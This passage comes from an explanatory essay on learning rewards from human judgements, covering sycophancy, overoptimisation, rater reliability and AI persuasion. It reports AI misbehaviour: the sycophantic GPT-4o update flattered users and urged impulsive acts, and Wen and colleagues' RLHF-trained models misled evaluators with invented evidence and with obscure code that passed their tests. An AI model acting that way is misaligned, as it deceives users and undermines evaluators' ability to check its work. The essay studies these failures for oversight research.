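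The HH-RLHF figures give a rough idea of how large this drift could be. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 35.5 times for every 24.9 times it lost, which implies a reward gap of ln(35.5/24.9), or 0.35. Suppose a reward model gives every agreeing answer this advantage, even when the user is wrong, and the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time. The trained policy then agrees with them 26% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 0.1. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because real training may stop well short of the best policy and a good reward model would also reward accuracy.

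A weaker penalty may also reverse the direction in which a policy shifts. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5, and the starting model gives corrections and agreeing answers equally often. Corrections score higher on average, and with β at 1 the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, to 48%, so a developer who tested only this mild optimisation would see sycophancy going down. With β at 0.5 the share jumps to 97%, because the policy now mostly gives the rare agreeing answers that score 5.

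Shapira and colleagues prove a similar rule for best-of-*n* sampling. If *U* is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change is *n* · Cov(*g*, *U*^(*n*−1)).

They tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on about 30–40%. On that minority, best-of-*n* sampling produced more sycophancy as *n* grew, while on the other prompts it produced less.

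The comparisons responsible may be hard to remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that discarding over 70% of a public preference dataset did not affect sycophancy, but training on only a small part of it did not produce sycophancy. The signal therefore seems to be spread thinly across the data. The subsets were selected at random and so kept the same mixture of examples, which means this result alone doesn't show what would happen if developers removed the comparisons that most reward agreement.

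Some sycophancy arises without any selection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average across 14 models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

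The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

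The correlated-response formula shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose visible quality *V* and hidden quality *H* have a correlation of −0.5, and the score is *V* + 0.6*H*. Taking the best of 15 raises *V* by 1.39 and *H* by 0.20. If the weight on *H* drops to 0.4, *V* rises by 1.59 and *H* falls by 0.20, so the second score looks better on any measure of visible quality. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's tests gave a similar picture. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

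Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

This is strong evidence that a model can please people in brief tests and still serve them badly. The evidence that thumbs-up votes caused the problem is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

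### Answers that persuade without being right

Wen and colleagues tried to measure this kind of drift directly by testing whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers trained one policy for this task against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, the model wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset, and the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average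 of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and ten students for the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. For a program, they had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

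| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators were wrong more than half the time when they judged the model trained with the task-specific reward model. They were no less careful after RLHF, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after it and spending slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained reading models backed wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and kept their arguments consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled,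 hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the earlier study's code and found what they regard as major bugs. During training on the reading task, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained, so the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but none of the passage, so they could not check the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

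They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, supplying the full passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing information, but their results don't establish this. When they cut the information again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the reasoning step must have mattered too. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. In the programming task, the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may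 have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues said that they limited the information by design, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the training as a standard pipeline and did not mention the cuts.

The human measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so optimising for persuasiveness can make errors harder to catch. But the reading task now offers little support for the claim that ordinary RLHF does this, because the policy there could hardly improve except by becoming more persuasive. The problems affect the programming result less, but nobody has repeated that experiment with them fixed.

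### Errors of the model and errors of the people

A high score can be wrong because the reward model incorrectly predicts what people would choose, or because people choose badly. Developers can tell which error occurred by showing the highest-scoring answers to the original choosers. If the choosers reject the answers, the reward model's prediction was wrong. If they approve the answers but a slower, more careful check finds them wrong, the choosers made the mistake. The robot hand and Wen and colleagues' trained models are examples of the second error, because people mistakenly approved what they produced.

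Gao and colleagues measured the reward model's errors in isolation. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to these labels and optimised policies against those models. They could then see how this optimisation changed the gold score, which they treated as the truth.

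The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This pattern is called *overoptimisation*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at *n* = 100, the gain would fall to zero only at about 5 million answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at up to 60,000.

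Random errors alone would not produce such a peak. If the reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score would be real, however far selection went. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training comparisons, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold.

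Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

Later work has found the same curve elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods with no separate reward model. Schweisthal and colleagues found that accuracy peaked and then fell on mathematics problems, whose answers are objectively right or wrong.

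Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat answers as having independent, normally distributed true scores with standard deviation *s*, and prove that no method can gain more than

*s* · √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so without enough comparisons, moving further from the starting policy can't help.

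Extra comparisons raise this limit very slowly. With *p* at 1, the gain is at most 4.17*s* with 3,000 comparisons and 5.16*s* with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by 24%. Aouad and colleagues tested the general form of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that it explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

All the experiments with gold models leave out human error, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

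### What the remedies can correct

The simplest remedy is to keep the policy close to where it started. This limits the harm from both kinds of error, but it also limits the benefit. In the correlated-response formula, it is equivalent to reducing *i*, which shrinks every change without reversing any. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. DeepSeek's use of preference rewards in only the last 400 steps of training is another form of early stopping. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with ln(*pM*), so that a policy moves further only when there are enough comparisons to guide it.

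Another approach is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat an answer's scores as less reliable when the models disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The strange answer has the higher average, at 2.5, but a program that compares the answers' lowest scores picks the ordinary one. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation. But disagreement reveals only errors that the models don't share. If the people who supplied the comparisons all missed a false claim, every model may score it highly.

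Fresh comparisons correct the reward model where the policy has moved beyond the model's training data, as they did for the endless rallies in *Pong*. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that if a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by *b* · *d* · ln *k*. Four stages would add about 1.39*bd*. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

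More comparisons from the same people under the same conditions cannot correct errors they make consistently. Evaluators who mistook the robot hand's position for a grasp would have approved it again in the next round. The white lines worked because they changed what the evaluators could see.

Developers who know which hidden trait is getting worse can penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing it. If *m*₁ is the average of e^(*r*/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the average over its corrections, the penalty is

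λ = β · ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

or zero if *m*₁ is the smaller. In the earlier illustration, where agreement earned an extra 0.35 in every case, λ is also 0.35 and the advantage disappears. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief. A policy trained against such a program could learn to imply agreement in ways the program misses.

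## When is human judgement a reliable target?

A developer can penalise a flaw only if somebody notices it, so penalising flaws still depends on human judgement. That judgement can be reliable in three senses. The same person may make the same choice when asked again (*repeatability*), different people may make the same choice (*agreement*), or people's choices may match a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion (*accuracy*).

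People can judge consistently and agree with each other but still be wrong, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows. The illusion uses two lines of equal length, one with fins that open outwards at its ends and the other with fins that fold back like arrowheads. Most people see the line with the outward fins as longer, however often they look. Most will still call it longer when it is slightly shorter than the other, and a reward model fitted to their choices will then score the shorter line higher.

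Disagreement between two people limits their average accuracy. When they give different answers to a question with two options and one right answer, one of them is wrong. If they agree on a fraction *a* of such questions, their average accuracy is therefore at most (1 + *a*)/2. With 63% agreement, their average accuracy could be as high as 81.5% or as low as 18.5%, because they may agree on wrong answers.

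### Repeating a choice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently the same person scored pairs of similar prompts in two datasets of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms. The median PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms participant did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. A stricter test would give people the same comparison twice, some weeks apart.

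Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people notice when someone replaces their choice with the opposite one. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenters then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and they gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

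*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 people comparing chatbot answers. Four times per person, the page for explaining their choice showed the rejected answer under a heading that labelled it as the one they had selected. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although it contained factual errors.

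People notice more swaps when they care about the subject. According to Wu, they notice a third to a half of swaps that concern moral and political attitudes. In other experiments, undetected swaps influenced people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions.

These results are good evidence that people's explanations are a poor check on their choices, but weaker evidence that the choices are arbitrary. Wu's participants could not see both answers when they gave their reasons, and some may have trusted the website more than their own memory. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked. In ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers, so the dataset records the choice the person made.

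Wu also measured how much damage unreliable choices could do, by reversing some of the choices in the HH-RLHF dataset before fitting reward models. If a fraction ε of choices is reversed at random, a win rate of *p* becomes

(1 − ε) · *p* + ε · (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 75% and ε at 10%, the win rate falls to 70% and the reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85, but the better answer still scores higher. Reward models are usually tested on how often they rank the preferred answer first, and this accuracy therefore falls very little. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of choices lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average reward gap required reversing 16% of choices for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one.

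When Wu reversed the clearest 30% of choices, the reward models stayed largely intact, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed the signal. The second result is worrying because people are probably least consistent on close pairs. However, the experiment overstates the likely harm, because someone who can't decide between two answers picks each about half the time, whereas Wu reversed all the close pairs.

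### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of their comparisons for InstructGPT. For HH-RLHF, Wu reports 63% agreement between the researchers and the crowdworkers, and his own participants agreed with the dataset's choices only 56.1% of the time. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collects people's choices between computer-generated images, and expert evaluators matched the original users' choices 68% of the time. People choosing at random would agree half the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because agreement falls when the candidates are closer in quality.

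An agreement rate alone does not show whether more votes would help. A rate of 63% could arise if every pair contains a better answer and each person independently picks it 75.5% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. A majority of five people would then find the better answer 90% of the time. The same rate could also arise if everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 74%, since 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 0.63. Extra votes on most pairs would then waste money. Developers can distinguish these cases only if several people judge the same pair and the dataset keeps their separate answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing these answers, and notes that the HelpSteer2 dataset at first gave only the average of five people's scores but now includes each person's.

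Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values as other causes. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a short summary" may want two sentences or two paragraphs, and evaluators have to guess which. Wu cites research that found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples and traced them to systematic causes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that people's demographic background predicted much of the disagreement in DICES, a dataset of safety judgements. A majority vote, even among careful people, would settle such disagreements in favour of whichever group supplied more evaluators.

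### Comparing essays and marking them

School examinations provide a better test of accuracy, because researchers can check an essay's score against the same pupil's other results. Some assessment organisations use *comparative judgement*, in which examiners pick the better of two essays and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. Its supporters argue, as Thurstone did, that people are better at comparing things than at rating them one at a time.

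*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, by Benton and Gallacher, compares comparative judgement with traditional marking on 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One set of examiners had compared the essays in randomly chosen pairs, and another 17 examiners had each marked all 150. Scores from the comparisons predicted pupils' other English results better than a single examiner's marks did. Almost half of this advantage disappeared when Benton and Gallacher adjusted each examiner's marks for severity by subtracting the examiner's average and dividing by the standard deviation.

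They then removed the comparisons while keeping everything else the same. For each pair that an examiner had compared, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 markers had given the two essays, and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. Scores fitted to these reconstructed choices predicted other results about as well as scores fitted to the examiners' actual choices. Putting two essays side by side therefore added nothing measurable, and the benefit seems to come from combining about 13 people's judgements of each essay.

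Comparing two essays took about 3.5 minutes, while marking one took roughly seven. But each essay needed so many comparisons that the whole exercise took about as long as marking every essay three times, and it predicted other results only about as well as marking every essay twice.

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) compared more methods on another exam. In "levels-only" marking, examiners place an essay in a broad level for each skill without choosing an exact mark. In rank ordering, they sort packs of ten essays from best to worst.

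| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with another essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marking | 1 | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (from earlier research) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rank ordering | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

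In Walland and Benton's study, three quick judgements against a simple scale took about as long as one detailed mark and predicted how well the pupil did on their other essay significantly better. Pairwise comparison also predicted this significantly better than detailed marking, but only with the maximum number of judgements, which took almost four times as long. Each method was tested on different essays, so small differences between the methods may be due to the samples. The reliability figures also come from different formulas and are only roughly comparable.

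Comparisons can still be a good choice for reward learning. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, they worked better than numerical scores even when a program gave the answers, so their advantage there does not depend on people being naturally better at comparing.

Benton and Gallacher also found that examiners scored very short essays badly but scored very long ones no higher than essays of average length, whether they compared the essays or marked them. The examiners were experienced and knew what the exam was supposed to reward, unlike many people who vote on chatbots.

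### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

The reliability figures for comparative judgement can themselves mislead. The usual one is *scale separation reliability*, which estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average squared error that the model estimates for each score. If SD² is 4 and MSE is 0.5, reliability is 0.875.

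Some software uses *adaptive* pairing, which makes each comparison more informative by matching essays whose scores so far are close. But in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability estimate above 0.8 from random data, whose true reliability is zero.

This can happen in a tournament decided by coin tosses. An essay that wins its first few tosses next meets other lucky winners. If it wins again, the Bradley–Terry model raises its score further because its opponents were highly rated. Losers meet other losers, and their scores fall in the same way. Few matches pair a lucky winner with an unlucky loser, so the data contain little that could bring the scores back together. SD² grows much faster than MSE, and the formula counts the extra spread as real.

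Something similar seems to have happened with Benton and Gallacher's 150 essays, which a separate group of examiners had compared using adaptive pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones, but the scores from random pairs better predicted pupils' other results.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the criticism led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and led No More Marking, which runs the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive method.

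A more transparent check is to split the judges into two random groups, fit scores to each group's choices separately and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated scale separation and this split-half correlation for 101 sets of comparisons from education and other fields. The median was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. The split-half correlation somewhat underestimates reliability, because each group supplies only half the data.

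Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons adaptively, favouring pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Such pairs are not typical, so a random sample of comparisons, kept out of training, gives a fairer estimate of how well a reward model predicts people's choices.

### Shared and private taste

Collecting more comparisons doesn't make people agree if their preferences differ. Kinnear and colleagues found unusually low reliability in three studies in which members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. Each participant made only a few comparisons, but the most likely reason for the low reliability is that people enjoy different foods.

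Researchers can separate differences in taste from carelessness by asking people to rate the same things twice. Suppose each person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, while the ratings of two different people correlate at 0.4. If everyone's ratings vary by the same amount, 80% of the variation is stable, and half of that stable variation is common to everyone. The other half is *private taste*, which a person holds consistently but other people don't share.

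Hönekopp (2006) used repeated ratings in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* and found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgements of how attractive faces are. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found more shared taste for faces and landscapes than for things people make, such as buildings and artworks.

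A reward model with one score per image can capture only the part of taste that people share, so it should work better for choosing attractive landscape photographs than for choosing paintings, even if people judge both equally carefully. Differences in taste may also help explain why ratings on Picbreeder bore so little relation to how long users had been breeding an image. Most of its images are closer to artworks than to photographs, and few have enough ratings for those differences to average out.

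For some qualities, people's opinions are the only standard available. *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack, 2011) describes an image-breeding program that favours parents able to produce kinds of image it has rarely produced before. Users rated this version as more "creative" and "novel" than versions that used random search or favoured images unlike earlier ones. Users who agree about what "creative" means can hardly be wrong about it. The ratings do not show whether anyone would still want the images a year later.

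### Seeing what others chose

Agreement can also come from people copying each other. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), known as the Music Lab study, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often previous visitors in the same world had downloaded each song.

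The download counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The effect was stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. If quality alone had decided success, each song would have done much the same in all eight worlds, since they had the same songs and similar visitors. Quality, as measured by the choices of visitors who could not see the counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

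Someone who saw only one of these worlds would have found strong agreement about the most popular song and might have concluded that it was the best. Picbreeder is a single such world. With so few ratings per image, two or three early enthusiasts could put an image on the front page and keep it prominent for a long time. It would help to hide an image's rating until a visitor has rated it, or to run two copies of the site with the same starting images and compare what becomes popular on each.

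Contractors who compare texts for reward learning normally work alone, which avoids this problem. Chatbot Arena hides the names of its chatbots until the user votes, so a model's reputation has less influence on the vote.

### Time, expertise and help

Expertise improves judgement only in some fields. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein conclude that professionals develop trustworthy intuition when their field has stable regularities that they can learn through long practice with feedback. Someone who compares chatbot answers all day gets practice, but usually no feedback on which of their preferred answers were wrong.

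In Benton and Gallacher's data, the marks of one expert, the Principal Examiner, predicted pupils' other results better than the average of two ordinary markers did. But the average of all 17 ordinary markers predicted them better still, although none of the 17 had marked that exam before.

Experts may not settle disagreements that come from different points of view. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a paper on safety tests of AI for mental health, cites research by Gordon and colleagues in which experts often failed to resolve disagreements among crowdworkers and brought professional differences of their own.

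Help from an AI model can make a large difference to human judgement, depending on what the model shows the person. In an early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported that people with little time to read a passage answered questions about it no better when they also saw arguments for two competing answers.

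*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a longer exchange. Over several rounds, two language models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a person who could not read the story chose between the answers. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, probably because a true answer is easier to argue for than a false one when an opponent can expose falsehoods.

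*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) extended this to subjects on which people already have opinions. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate between two models improved their accuracy more than a conversation with a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side.

An assistant that gives its own verdict may replace the person's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. The assistant raised accuracy overall, but people relied on it too much when they could see its conclusions, explanations and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. OpenAI's white lines in the robot-hand task likewise gave people more visual information without suggesting a verdict.

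### When the candidate is good at persuading

In a debate, an opponent can point out errors to the chooser, but someone facing a single persuasive model has no such protection. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive models are in this situation, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The model shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the proposals, had done about eight hours of paid research and could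 earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with the model that had beaten them. The software showed them what the model would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the model was still 4.1 points ahead. The model normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second. When the researchers made it write like a person, with messages of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, the gap disappeared.

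Speed and length let the model make more checkable claims in a conversation, about 37 normally compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. But slowing the model changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't prove that people were persuaded by the claims themselves.

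People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were just as closely associated with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

The model was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

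Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the model's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. Much of the approval people feel straight after a conversation, when chatbots collect thumbs-up ratings, may therefore be temporary.

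Hackenburg and colleagues told models to persuade people and measured opinions and donations, not whether people could pick the better of two answers. A model trained on human approval is not told to persuade, but training will favour persuasive writing if it wins comparisons. These experiments make that risk more plausible but don't show how often it happens in ordinary reward learning. Wen and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence, despite their bugs.

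### Conditions for relying on people's choices

The conditions below make human choices a safer target, but the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Condition | Evidence | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the quality by inspecting the candidate | Evaluators could teach a robot to do a backflip, but wrongly approved a robot hand when they could not judge depth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people hardly noticed false claims. | The researchers judged the backflip themselves, by eye. |
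| The chooser gets quick feedback | Kahneman and Klein found that trustworthy intuition develops through practice with feedback. | Their conclusions come from professions such as firefighting and nursing, not from people comparing AI outputs. |
| The chooser is an expert | In Benton and Gallacher's data, one senior examiner predicted pupils' results better than two ordinary markers. | This was a single examiner, and 17 ordinary markers together did better. Experts in other fields often disagree. |
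| People choose independently | In the Music Lab study, visible download counts made success less predictable. | The study used songs. The best and worst songs still mostly ended up where independent listeners would have put them. |
| Nobody has optimised the candidate against the chooser | Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training. Hackenburg and colleagues' models changed opinions more than expert debaters did. | Wen and colleagues' reading task had serious bugs, and the persuasion experiments did not test whether people could identify right answers. |

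## What happens when an AI model does the choosing?

AI models can compare candidates without getting tired, so researchers have tried using them in place of people. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), models replaced every user of Picbreeder. They bred many recognisable images, but with much less variety than people had. Developers of language models also use AI judges to make the comparisons that a reward model learns from.

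### Picbreeder with models as users

The choosers were vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of a session, the software showed the model 100 published images: 20 each from the top-rated, best recent, most branched, latest and a random selection. The model branched from one of them or started from random images. It then picked parents from 15 images in each of 20 generations and published one image with a title. Separate copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5.

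Each run had 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated it with six random seeds. They compared the results with an archive of 9,758 images that people had published on the original site.

The copy differs from Picbreeder in a few important ways. Picbreeder's users could stop whenever they liked, and their sessions ranged from one generation to 765. The models had to continue for 20 generations because, when they were free to stop, they published almost every minor variation of an image. The paper describes the models as having no explicit objective, but they were instructed "to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's users had no such instruction, and one of the most productive preferred plain shapes and straight lines.

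The image networks may also differ from Picbreeder's. The paper's list of functions for their inner nodes doesn't include the Gaussian, which gave many Picbreeder images their left-right symmetry. Cosine is on the list and can also produce symmetry, so the omission may have little effect.

### Four measures of an archive

*Semantic recall* measures how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns for things that can be pictured. A neural network converts words and images into lists of numbers, which are similar when a word fits an image. For each noun, the program finds the image that fits best:

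semantic recall = average over all nouns of (highest similarity to any image)

Higher scores are better under this formula. The paper's main text instead defines the measure as the sum of the distances between each noun and its nearest image, so lower scores would be better. That definition can't match the published scores, because a sum of 0.089 over 1,824 nouns would mean that every noun had an almost perfect image. The main text's definition is probably a mistake, since the appendix describes a companion measure as an average of best similarities and the paper treats higher scores as better in its results.

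*Visual coverage* measures how varied the images in an archive are. The program picks 100 images that are as unlike each other as possible, then measures how far each remaining image is from the nearest of the 100. The largest of these distances is the score, and a higher score means a more varied archive. *Semantic coverage* does the same with a one-sentence caption that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for each image. *Tree balance* is low when most images descend from a few that the choosers branched from repeatedly.

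| Chooser | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of picks random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
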